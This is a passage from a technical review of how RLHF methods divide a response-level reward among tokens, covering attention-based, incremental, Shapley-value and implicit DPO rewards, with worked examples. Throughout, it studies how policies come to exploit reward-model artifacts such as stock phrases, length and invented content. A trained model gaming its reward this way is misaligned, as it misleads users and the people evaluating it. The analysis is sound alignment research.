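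Actual value networks are less reliable. Zhang notes that researchers still dispute the quality of PPO's estimates for language models. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) cites an earlier paper, *VinePPO*, which found that standard value networks estimate expected returns poorly on reasoning tasks. The worse the value estimates, the more an exact split can speed up the learning of both artifacts and real improvements.

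### Shares computed from the finished response

Many methods read the shares off the finished response, for instance from the reward model's attention to each token. Let $w_t(y)$ be the share of token $t$, with all shares adding up to one, so that $r_t = w_t(y)\,R(y)$. The reward-to-go of token $t$ is then $R(y) - D_t$, where

$$D_t = \sum_{k<t} w_k(y)\,R(y)$$

is the amount that earlier tokens receive. Leaving out $D_t$ is harmless if the choice of token $t$ cannot affect it. Here it can, because the size of every share and the score itself depend on what the policy writes later. The average signal for writing token $a$ in state $s_t$ becomes

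$$\tilde A_t(a) = A_t(a) - \Big(\mathbb{E}[D_t \mid s_t, a] - \mathbb{E}[D_t \mid s_t]\Big).$$

A token gets too much credit if its presence reduces the reward assigned to earlier tokens, and too little if it increases that reward. This error doesn't affect the first token because no tokens come before it.

In the two-choice example, suppose the second position receives 90 per cent of the score when the keyword is there and 30 per cent when it isn't. The average score is 1 with the keyword and 0.5 without it, so the keyword's gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. The formula gives the same result. The answer receives 0.1 on average with the keyword and 0.35 without it, and adding this difference of 0.25 to the true gain of 0.5 gives 0.75.

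| How the score is divided | Second position, with keyword | Second position, without | Keyword's gain | Good answer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Exact split | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Share of 90% with keyword, 30% without | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Share of 20% with keyword, 30% without | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Always half each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

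(The columns for the second position show its average reward-to-go.)

Each response has the same total reward in every row, but the keyword's gain ranges from 0.05 to 0.75. A small policy-gradient step raises the probability of each choice in proportion to its gain. With shares of 90 and 30 per cent, the keyword's probability rises three quarters as fast as the good answer's, instead of half as fast. This is amplification in the sense defined earlier, because the ratio doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved. With shares of 20 and 30 per cent, redistribution almost eliminates the keyword's gain, but it would also almost eliminate the gain of a useful sentence in the same position.

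The bias also depends on the reward model's zero point. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between scores, so adding one point to every response's score leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But in the 90 and 30 per cent case, adding the point raises the keyword's gain from 0.75 to 1.35.

More training doesn't correct the bias. Suppose the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.5$ and the starting model uses the keyword half the time. Under response-level reward, the best policy uses it in $e^{0.5/0.5}/(1+e^{0.5/0.5})$, or 73 per cent, of responses. With hindsight shares of 90 and 30 per cent, the keyword's gain after a good answer is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.05, and training settles only when the keyword follows 89 per cent of good answers. The biased gradient therefore moves the model away from the best policy, which is still the one at 73 per cent. A perfect value network wouldn't help,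 because the reward-to-go it predicts would itself be wrong.

Even an equal split among tokens can create a length bias that the reward model doesn't have, because each token's share depends on the final length. This happens when the split is combined with reward-to-go, which credits each token with the rewards from that point onward. Suppose a policy has written 100 tokens and can either stop or continue to 200, and the response scores 2 points either way. If it stops, the end token receives 1/101 of the score, about 0.02 points. If it continues, the remaining 100 tokens receive half the score, or 1 point, so continuing looks almost a whole point better. With a score of −2, stopping looks better by the same amount.

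Earlier work on shaping explains why the standard guarantees don't cover these cases. Forbes and colleagues require extra rewards to be "future-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on later actions, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates the requirement. Shares computed from the finished response violate it. Forbes and colleagues also describe a similar failure. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a general way to turn rewards into potentials in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that its guarantee held only for the first action of an episode.

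Chan and colleagues present their attention-based method as potential-based shaping, but the potential in their proof contains the score and attention weights of the finished response. Because the total reward is fixed, the best policy doesn't change, but the proof doesn't show that later tokens keep their advantages. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that computing contributions from later parts of a sequence can produce rewards with high variance, and they prefer to use differences between successive predictions. In the keyword example, bias is a second reason to prefer these differences.

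Information from later in the response can be harmless. Mesnard and colleagues prove that an estimate may use hindsight without bias if the information is independent of the action, given the state. In their example, Alice plays badly at football but wins because of a strong teammate. Her play didn't affect the teammate's skill, so she can discount the win once she knows how good the teammate was. They also give a correction for dependent information, but it requires that the information never rule out an action the policy could have taken. In the keyword example, a share of 90 per cent reveals that the keyword is present, so the correction doesn't apply.

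### What the training algorithm can add

So far the signal has been the plain reward-to-go. PPO usually uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE) instead, which Schulman and colleagues developed for simulated robots. Without discounting, it computes

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the value network's estimate and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the reward-to-go minus $V(s_t)$, so errors in $V$ add noise but no bias. Below 1, the estimate gives less weight to distant rewards, which reduces noise but introduces bias if $V$ is wrong. Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99.

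This bias can favour artifacts whose reward comes immediately. Suppose a response opens with a keyword that adds 0.5 to the reward and a plan that adds 1, but only by leading to a correct answer 100 tokens later. The value network is untrained and outputs zero everywhere, and $\lambda$ is 0.95. With an exact split, the keyword's gain is 0.5 and the plan's is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. With response-level reward, the whole score arrives at the end, so both gains shrink by nearly the same factor and the plan's stays about twice the keyword's. Finer credit therefore makes the policy favour the artifact early in training, even though the split is exact. The effect fades as the value network learns to predict the reward from good plans, and setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoids it.

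With clipping, lower noise can also strengthen an artifact. PPO clipping limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by a set proportion, often 20 per cent, that sample stops contributing to the update. If the keyword and the good answer both reach this limit, their probabilities rise by the same proportion, although the answer earns twice the reward. Noise normally limits the keyword's rise. A response with the keyword and a poor answer scores −0.25 relative to the overall average of 0.75, and such samples keep lowering the keyword's probability after the positive ones have stopped raising it. An exact split removes these negative samples, so the keyword is more likely to reach the limit.

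Normalization changes the relative size of the signals more directly. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half the answers in a group are good and nothing else varies, the normalized scores are +1 and −1. If all the answers are equally good and half contain the keyword, the normalized scores are also +1 and −1, although the raw difference is only half as large. GRPO can therefore amplify artifacts on easy prompts even with a response-level reward. Under an exact split, an algorithm that normalized each position separately would amplify them in every group, because it would scale the keyword's 0.5 and the answer's 1 to the same range.

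Methods that weight GRPO's shared advantage token by token, like that of Hu and colleagues, don't change the reward itself. Lafuente-Mercado uses weights that add up to one within each response. If such weights are equal in the two-choice example, the keyword's push is half as strong as the answer's. If the keyword position gets 90 per cent of the weight when the keyword is present and 30 per cent when it is absent, the keyword's push is three quarters as strong as the answer's. If those shares are 20 and 30 per cent, it is one sixth as strong. The best policy for the reward is the same in each case, but the weighted updates aren't guaranteed to lead to it.

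Lafuente-Mercado compared several ways of weighting tokens, keeping the algorithm, training settings and number of sampled responses the same. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained for 100 steps on maths problems and earned a reward for each correct final answer. With one attempt at each of 200 held-out problems, equal weights gave the highest accuracy, 62 per cent. Weights based on how much each token reduced the model's uncertainty gave 60 per cent, and those based on how improbable each token was gave 52 per cent. With four attempts per problem, the uncertainty-based weights did best, at 70 per cent against 67.5 for equal weights. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The experiment isolates the choice of token weights better than most, but its reward came from correctness labels, so it does not test the effect of artifacts in preference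 data.

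## Choosing how to read token credit from a response-level reward model

A developer can get token rewards from a response-level reward model without collecting new data. The options include dividing the score evenly among tokens, dividing it according to the reward model's attention, scoring the response as it grows, and blanking out parts of the response to see how the score changes. All of these methods leave an artifact's reward in the total, but they assign it to different tokens, which can change how strongly training reinforces the artifact compared with the rest of the response.

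Suppose a user asks whether a lorry can cross a bridge, and the policy answers in three sentences of equal length. The first gives the bridge's weight limit, the second correctly concludes that the lorry can cross, and the third is "I hope this helps!" The reward model gives 2 points for the limit and the correct conclusion together, none for either alone, and 0.5 points for the closing line. A wrong conclusion or a neutral closing line of the same length would get no points. As before, a sentence's gain is its average reward-to-go minus the average reward-to-go of the alternative.

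| Method | Reward: limit | Reward: conclusion | Reward: closing line | Conclusion's gain | Closing line's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level reward | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Even split | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Attention, with shares of 10, 10 and 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Scores of partial responses | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values (blanking out parts) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

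These figures follow from the example's assumptions, including the attention shares, not from a published source. The closing line gains a quarter as much as the conclusion under response-level reward, an eighth as much under the even split, and half as much with Shapley values.

### Even splits and attention

An even split gives each of a response's $T$ tokens a reward of $R/T$. If every response has the same length, the reward-to-go at position $t$ is $(T-t+1)/T$ of the score. The first token therefore keeps its full gain and the last keeps only $1/T$ of its own, so the even split favours early tokens. If the friendly line opened the response instead of closing it, its gain would be 0.5 and the conclusion's only 0.67. When lengths vary, each token's share depends on $T$, which is unknown until the response ends. This creates the length bias described in the previous section.

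Attention Based Credit (ABC), from Chan and colleagues, replaces the equal shares with attention weights. These positive numbers sum to one and determine how much each token contributes when a language model combines information from different positions. ABC takes the weights from the reward model's last layer, at the position where the model produces its score. It averages them over the layer's attention heads, rescales the response tokens' weights to sum to one, and multiplies each by the score. These weights also depend on the finished response.

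An attention weight shows how much a token feeds into the last layer, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all of ABC's token rewards therefore have the same sign as the score. In a response with a negative score, even a keyword that raised the score gets a negative reward. Because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point, adding a constant to every score can reverse the sign of every token reward.

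Credit may also go to tokens far from the words that earned the reward. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that calls some scenes disturbing but part of a "powerful and moving story". ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. The paper suggests this happens partly because much of the processing takes place in earlier layers, so the last layer's attention misses it. With so much of the credit on the full stop, ABC behaves much like response-level reward.

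Chan and colleagues' proof that ABC keeps the same best policy has another problem besides its use of the finished response. Their potential is the part of the score assigned so far, so at the last token it equals the whole score instead of dropping to zero. Their proof covers a version that adds the attention rewards to the original score, so every response receives twice its original score. This doesn't change which policy is best unless there is a KL penalty, in which case doubling the score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The best policy in the earlier example would then open 99.7 per cent of its answers with "Certainly" instead of 86 per cent.

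The experiments avoid this by using attention to distribute a fraction $m$ of the score across tokens and adding the remaining $1-m$ at the end. Chan and colleagues say their proof would fail at $m=1$, but the optimum is unchanged there too, because the total equals the original score. Cao and colleagues' proof for their own method also relies on equal totals. Neither proof establishes whether individual tokens keep their advantages.

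### Scoring the response as it grows

RED, the method of Li and colleagues, applies the reward model's scoring layer at every token and pays each token the change in score:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

This is a form of the potential-based shaping described earlier, so RED leaves exact advantages unchanged and doesn't use the finished response. In Li and colleagues' example, a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the opening "Yes" gets the largest reward. An artifact in the opening would also get its reward immediately if the partial score reflects it.

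Scores for partial responses may be poor, because preference training fits only the score at the end of a complete response. Li and colleagues had 20 people each judge ten examples on whether the token rewards made the most important words stand out. The judges found the rewards reasonable in 97 per cent of cases. Judges can spot rewards on irrelevant words this way, but they may not notice when an important-looking phrase gets too much reward.

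Li and colleagues also tested RED with random noise added to every token's reward. The noise was as large as the normal spread of rewards within the response, and they corrected the final reward to keep the total fixed. RED still outperformed response-level reward. With the total fixed, the noise in a token's reward-to-go comes only from the rewards of earlier tokens, so on average it can't favour one next token over another. The experiment therefore doesn't test how RED handles systematic errors that favour a keyword.

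RED may still favour artifacts early in training. Li and colleagues ran PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, and in the earlier example that setting made an immediate keyword bonus outweigh a useful plan.

### Removing parts of the finished response

SCAR measures what each part of a response adds to the score. It blanks out some parts, scores what is left, and records how much the score changes when a part returns. A part's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average change over every order in which the parts could return:

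$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq U\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $U$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the score with only the parts in $S$ present. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ scores, so Cao and colleagues group words by grammar and use an approximation that needs about $n^2$ scores. In one summarisation experiment, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours when the parts were single tokens and 7 when they were phrases, and the two runs reached similar rewards.

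If the score is the sum of what each part adds, SCAR gives each part exactly its own contribution, even when that is negative. In the film review, "moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" gets +2.2, while "disturbing to sit through" lowers the score. SCAR is therefore well suited to finding a keyword that the reward model scores too highly, even for a developer who doesn't plan to train on the token rewards.

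Training on Shapley values is riskier because they divide a joint contribution equally. In the bridge example, half of the conclusion's 2 points go to the sentence before it. A reward-to-go leaves out earlier rewards, so the conclusion's gain falls from 2 to 1. The closing line adds its 0.5 points independently, so its gain stays at 0.5. SCAR can therefore amplify artifacts that raise the reward on their own, such as stock phrases, relative to content whose value depends on what came before. In two of their three tasks, Cao and colleagues assigned a fifth of the score at the end in the usual way, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

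SCAR also divides a small amount of reward equally among the parts of a response. It sets the score of an empty response to zero, and the amount divided is the difference between zero and the score the reward model would have given. Each part's reward therefore depends slightly on how many parts the finished response has.

### What the higher rewards consist of

Chan et al. and Cao et al. tested their methods on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and replies to user requests. Within each experiment, they kept the PPO settings the same and changed only how the score was divided among tokens, so the comparisons isolate credit assignment well. The film review reward came from a sentiment classifier, while the other reward models were trained on preference data.

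| Task | Experiment | Response-level reward | Even split | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 (ABC) |
| Summaries | Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 (ABC) |
| Dialogue | Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 (ABC) |
| Film reviews | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 (SCAR) |
| Summaries | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 (SCAR) |
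| Dialogue | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 (SCAR) |

In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the even split achieved 86 per cent of ABC's improvement, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward out, not from finding the right tokens. But the even split did worse than response-level reward on film reviews. Cao and colleagues found the opposite on both tasks, although they used Chan and colleagues' code and the same dialogue reward model. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over all of training, so faster learning raised the score, while Cao and colleagues measured it at the end.

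Dense rewards also made training more reliable. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to run longer, up to 140–160 tokens, response-level runs often found a good policy and then lost it. Those that succeeded did about as well as they had on short reviews. Runs with ABC or the even split stayed stable and earned higher rewards than they had on short reviews. Chan and colleagues didn't tune the settings extensively, so better ones might have prevented the failures. More reliable training can also lead a policy to exploit an artifact more consistently.

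ABC earned more reward than response-level training at almost every KL divergence, and SCAR did the same on film reviews. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvements are genuine. The result makes gibberish a less likely explanation, but artifacts like "Certainly" add little KL divergence, so separating them from quality requires another measure.

Chan and colleagues compared their policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model chooses the better of two answers. The model chose the ABC policy's answer over the response-level policy's 69.32 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues didn't report answer lengths or a length-controlled win rate. Their reward model was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, and Zhao and colleagues found a length bias in reward models trained on data from the same source. Longer answers could therefore have raised both the reward and the win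 rate.

Chan and colleagues suggest that better value estimates explain the improvement, noting that ABC greatly reduced the value network's error. Part of that reduction may be automatic, because ABC gives some of the score earlier in the response and so leaves the network less to predict near the end. Chan and colleagues also warn that optimising the reward better could worsen over-fitting to the reward model. They saw no sign that ABC over-fitted more than response-level training, but say they did not explore the question fully.

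SCAR's rewards can be compared more directly with a judge's verdicts, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in score into a predicted win rate. In dialogue, SCAR scored 0.38 points higher than response-level reward, which predicts a win rate of 59 per cent, close to the 56.3 per cent that a language model judge gave it. For summaries, SCAR scored 2.75 points higher, which predicts 94 per cent, but the judge preferred it only 61.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because it uses average scores, and the judge's preferences may differ from the annotators'. Even so, much of the extra reward for summaries seems to have brought little extra quality. Unlimited growth in length can't be the cause, because summaries were limited to 53 tokens.

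RED's results are also mixed. Li and colleagues trained on Nectar, a set of chat prompts with preference labels from GPT-4, and also used GPT-4 as the judge, so the judge may share the labels' biases. Starting from LLaMA3, response-level PPO raised the average reward from 2.51 to 3.97, and RED raised it to 5.63. But RED and response-level PPO beat the starting model by about the same margin. RED won 44.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 31.5 per cent, while response-level PPO won 38 per cent and lost 25.5 per cent. When the two were compared directly, RED won 41 per cent and lost 29 per cent. With the older LLaMA model, RED substantially improved both the reward and GPT-4's judgements. ABC's average reward was lower than response-level PPO's with both models, at −0.43 against 1.46 for LLaMA and 2.48 against 3.97 for LLaMA3. Li and colleagues suggest that attention fails to capture the reward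 model's true credits.

RED also moved the policy further from its starting model, so these comparisons don't hold the KL divergence fixed. Li and colleagues don't report response lengths, but one of their examples shows how an artifact might develop. When asked whether shops still sell Winnie-the-Pooh books, a policy trained with response-level reward said yes in a short paragraph. The RED policy added a numbered list of six more books, including titles that A. A. Milne never wrote. A single example can't show whether RED caused this.

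In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained on a helpfulness score minus a harm score. RED reduced harm in four of five settings. In the fifth, helpfulness rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but harm rose from 0.85 to 2.05, and the share of safe answers fell from 44 to 37 per cent. The training target therefore fell from 0.48 to 0.22, so the run is better described as a failure to optimise the reward than as a policy exploiting the helpfulness score.

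### Sentences first, then tokens

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that token-level credit is often too fine because people judge sentences or larger units, such as when they decide whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. They say that dividing a noisy response-level score among tokens can amplify uncertainty in the reward and spread "local artifacts from the reward model". In an appendix, they add that very fine credit can amplify spurious correlations.

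Their method first divides credit among sentences. It makes up to three variants of each sentence by deleting one word at a time, and records how the score and the sentence's embedding (its numerical representation) change. A regression on these changes estimates the direction in which the sentence influences the score. A formula based on bargaining theory then gives larger shares to sentences that influence the score strongly and in similar directions, and is meant to keep any one sentence from dominating the rest. Finally, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

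In practice, these shares only adjust the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\kappa) + \kappa\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big].$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, $\kappa$ sets how much the shares matter, and clipping limits extreme values. The shares depend on the finished response. Every token's advantage keeps the sign of $A$, so training still makes "I hope this helps!" more likely when it appears in a good response and less likely when it appears in a bad one. If deleting "hope" changes the score, the sentence can get a larger share and therefore a larger update. The small network learns from the same shared advantage, which doesn't separately show which tokens affected the score.

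Chen and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a preference-trained reward model. They compared it with response-level PPO and with versions that used only the sentence shares or only the token shares. The table gives averages over three runs and each version's record in pairwise comparisons against response-level PPO.

| Version | Change in training objective per step, first 1,000 steps | Same, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL divergence, steps 5,000–6,000 | Wins and losses against response-level PPO |
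|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level PPO | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 | – |
| Sentence shares only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 | 48.5% and 39.1% |
| Token shares only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 | 51.4% and 38.8% |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 53.3% and 38.3% |

The sentence-based versions had the steadiest objective early in training, which fits the argument. But token shares alone were also steadier than response-level reward in both periods, and they did slightly better than sentence shares alone in the pairwise comparisons. The reported spreads are large. For token shares in the first period, the average change was 0.0062 with a spread of 0.0234. Chen and colleagues also measured instability by the variance of the reward scores. Late in training, this variance was higher for all three finer versions (0.40 to 0.45) than for response-level PPO (0.24), and it was highest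 for the full method.

In the first 500 steps at higher learning rates, token shares alone led to larger fluctuations and faster growth in KL divergence than the full method. Chen and colleagues also show one run in which ABC and SCAR collapsed at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The KL divergence kept rising while the reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. This suggests that the two methods can be unstable, but it isn't evidence that the policy exploited an artifact, since that would have raised the reward.

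These experiments test whether the method trains stably and produces preferred answers, not whether finer credit amplifies artifacts. Testing for amplification would require planting an artifact or adding noise to the preference data, then measuring how much of it each version learned. Chen and colleagues did neither, and they report no response lengths. They argue on theoretical grounds that dividing the reward makes the size of an update depend less on length, but this doesn't fully apply to the version they ran. Its token weights average one before clipping, so a response with twice as many tokens still gets about twice the total weight in the update.

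Results from the token-level methods also weaken the general claim. RED worked with noisy token rewards, and SCAR remained competitive in Chen and colleagues' own tests. With a smaller Gemma policy, their full method had a clear but moderate lead over SCAR, winning 45.6 per cent of comparisons and losing 35.3 per cent. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it won 44.4 per cent and lost 49.6 per cent, with a reward model as the judge.

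The concern about artifacts is more convincing when applied to particular ways of dividing the score. Shapley values can strengthen a stock phrase relative to a conclusion that depends on earlier sentences, whether they assign credit to tokens or whole sentences. RED assigns credit to single tokens but avoids this bias because it never uses the finished response. In theory, RED is therefore the safest of the methods that keep the reward model fixed, provided the value estimates are good enough to prevent early rewards from dominating.

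## Using reward models that score tokens or steps directly

A developer can use a reward model that scores tokens or steps directly, rather than dividing up an existing score. This can change a response's total reward, so the new model may reward artifacts that a response-level model trained on the same data would not. One option is an implicit reward model, which computes token rewards from the probabilities of two language models and is usually trained on preferences. Another is a process reward model, which is usually trained on correctness labels.

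### Token rewards from a pair of language models

The best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses. DPO therefore trains a language model $\pi_\theta$ on preference pairs with $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the difference between the two log-probabilities, in place of a reward model's score. Afterwards, the same quantity can score new responses. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the score is a sum with one term per token:

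$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy opened with "Certainly" 86 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. The keyword's implicit reward is $0.1 \times \ln(0.86/0.10)$, or about 0.22, and that of any other opening is $0.1 \times \ln(0.14/0.90)$, or about −0.19. The difference is about 0.4 points, which matches what the response-level reward model gave the keyword. A perfect implicit reward model therefore assigns the artifact to the right token without changing its size.

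Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, show that, in general, each token's log-ratio under the exact best policy equals the token's reward plus the change in value it causes. The values cancel when the log-ratios are summed over a response, so the total differs from the true total reward only by a constant for each prompt. This is potential-based shaping with the best policy's value as the potential, and it leaves every exact advantage unchanged. Any additional bias must therefore come from errors in the trained model.

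Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), trains a DPO model, freezes it and runs PPO with the token reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and the second term is the usual KL penalty. At the last token, RTO adds the score of a small response-level reward model, which Zhong and colleagues say helps prevent extremely long or extremely short responses. They also advise keeping $\beta_1$ small so that the DPO reward doesn't dominate.

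A theoretical argument for token rewards is that they can make search faster. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that receives only a score for each full response may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. Exact token rewards let it rule out every response that shares a bad opening, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts. The argument assumes that the token rewards are correct. If they are too high for some artifact, the learner will also find responses with that artifact faster.

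Zhong and colleagues tested RTO on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences over chat responses. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | PPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 8.58 | 12.23 | 12.89 | 22.45 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.22 | 17.40 | 19.47 | 27.00 |
| Arena-Hard | 8.9 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 9.2 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 20.3 |

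RTO's lead over PPO shrinks from 9.6 to 7.5 points when AlpacaEval controls for length, and from 5.8 to 4.1 when Arena-Hard controls for style. The judges' bias toward length and formatting may therefore explain about a quarter of the lead. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter response-level reward model, while RTO combined the DPO model with a 1-billion-parameter response-level one.

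### Why implicit rewards depend on particular words

An explicit reward model is an ordinary reward model, with an extra layer that outputs the score. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same preferences. Neither kind had an advantage on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 per cent of experiments, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. Lin and colleagues also used each kind to rank new responses for two further rounds of DPO on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The length-controlled win rate reached 13.9 per cent with the explicit model and 11.1 per cent with the implicit one. Both reward models scored whole responses, so the difference comes from the type of model rather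 than granularity.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues against one suggested explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it can raise a response's reward only by becoming more likely to write that response. The paper proves that an implicit reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. It also reports that a small model trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, did so with 99.3 per cent accuracy but never wrote a correct one.

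Their own explanation concerns how training on one pair affects the rewards of other responses. Let $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$ be the list of numbers that the language model computes for prompt $x$ and response $y$. If training changes only the extra layer, one step on a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ changes an explicit model's reward for another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y},\; \mathbf{h}_{x,y_w} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y_l} \big\rangle.$$

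Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the angle brackets measure how well two lists align. Since these lists tend to encode meaning, the reward rises for a response that means the same as the winner, even if the two share no words.

In an implicit model, the change also depends on the words themselves. Suppose a model gives one-word answers, choosing "yes" and "sure" 40 per cent of the time each and "no" and "nope" 10 per cent each. One training step on a preference for "yes" over "no" raises the model's score for "yes" by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and lowers its score for "no" by $\varepsilon$. Keeping the sum of the probabilities at one then subtracts $0.3\varepsilon$ from every word's log-probability. The net effect is that "yes" gains $0.7\varepsilon$, "no" loses $1.3\varepsilon$, and "sure" and "nope" each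 lose $0.3\varepsilon$. The reward for "sure" has fallen even though it means the same as "yes", and it is still equal to the reward for "nope".

Razin and colleagues prove this for all one-word responses, assuming that the lists $\mathbf{h}$ stay fixed. An implicit model ranks pairs of words it never saw in training no better than chance, however long it trains, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the lists separate good words from bad ones. In longer responses, the change in reward is the sum of effects from every pair of token positions. Matching tokens in similar contexts move the reward towards that of the training response, and different tokens in similar contexts can move it away.

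Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement ("A truthful reply is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models reversed the preference, choosing correctly only about 2 per cent of the time.

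### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses, keeping the same preferred response in each pair. The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair correctly, averaged over the six models and three runs of each.

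| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same pairs in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones on every version of the chat data. But paraphrasing barely changed the gap (10.6 points before, 10.8 after) and translation narrowed it, so these results alone don't show that rewording hurts implicit models more. Razin and colleagues argue that the held-out responses already differ in wording from the training ones, which would explain the gap before any rewording.

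Their maths experiment supports the explanation better. After training on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions, the explicit and implicit models both ranked 97 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which come from a different source, the explicit models scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit models 51.5 per cent. The preferred responses were correct solutions, so the implicit models' weakness doesn't depend on human taste in the labels.

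But when the subject changed altogether, implicit models did as well or better. After training on chat, they beat explicit models by 22 points on RewardBench's maths pairs and by 8 on its code pairs, and matched them on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. A developer who trains a reward model on chat and then uses it for code could therefore do better with an implicit one.

The weakness also doesn't seem to come from using every token. Razin and colleagues built an explicit model that averaged $\mathbf{h}$ over all the response's tokens, and it kept its advantage. A reward model that scores tokens or segments with an extra layer may therefore avoid the problem.

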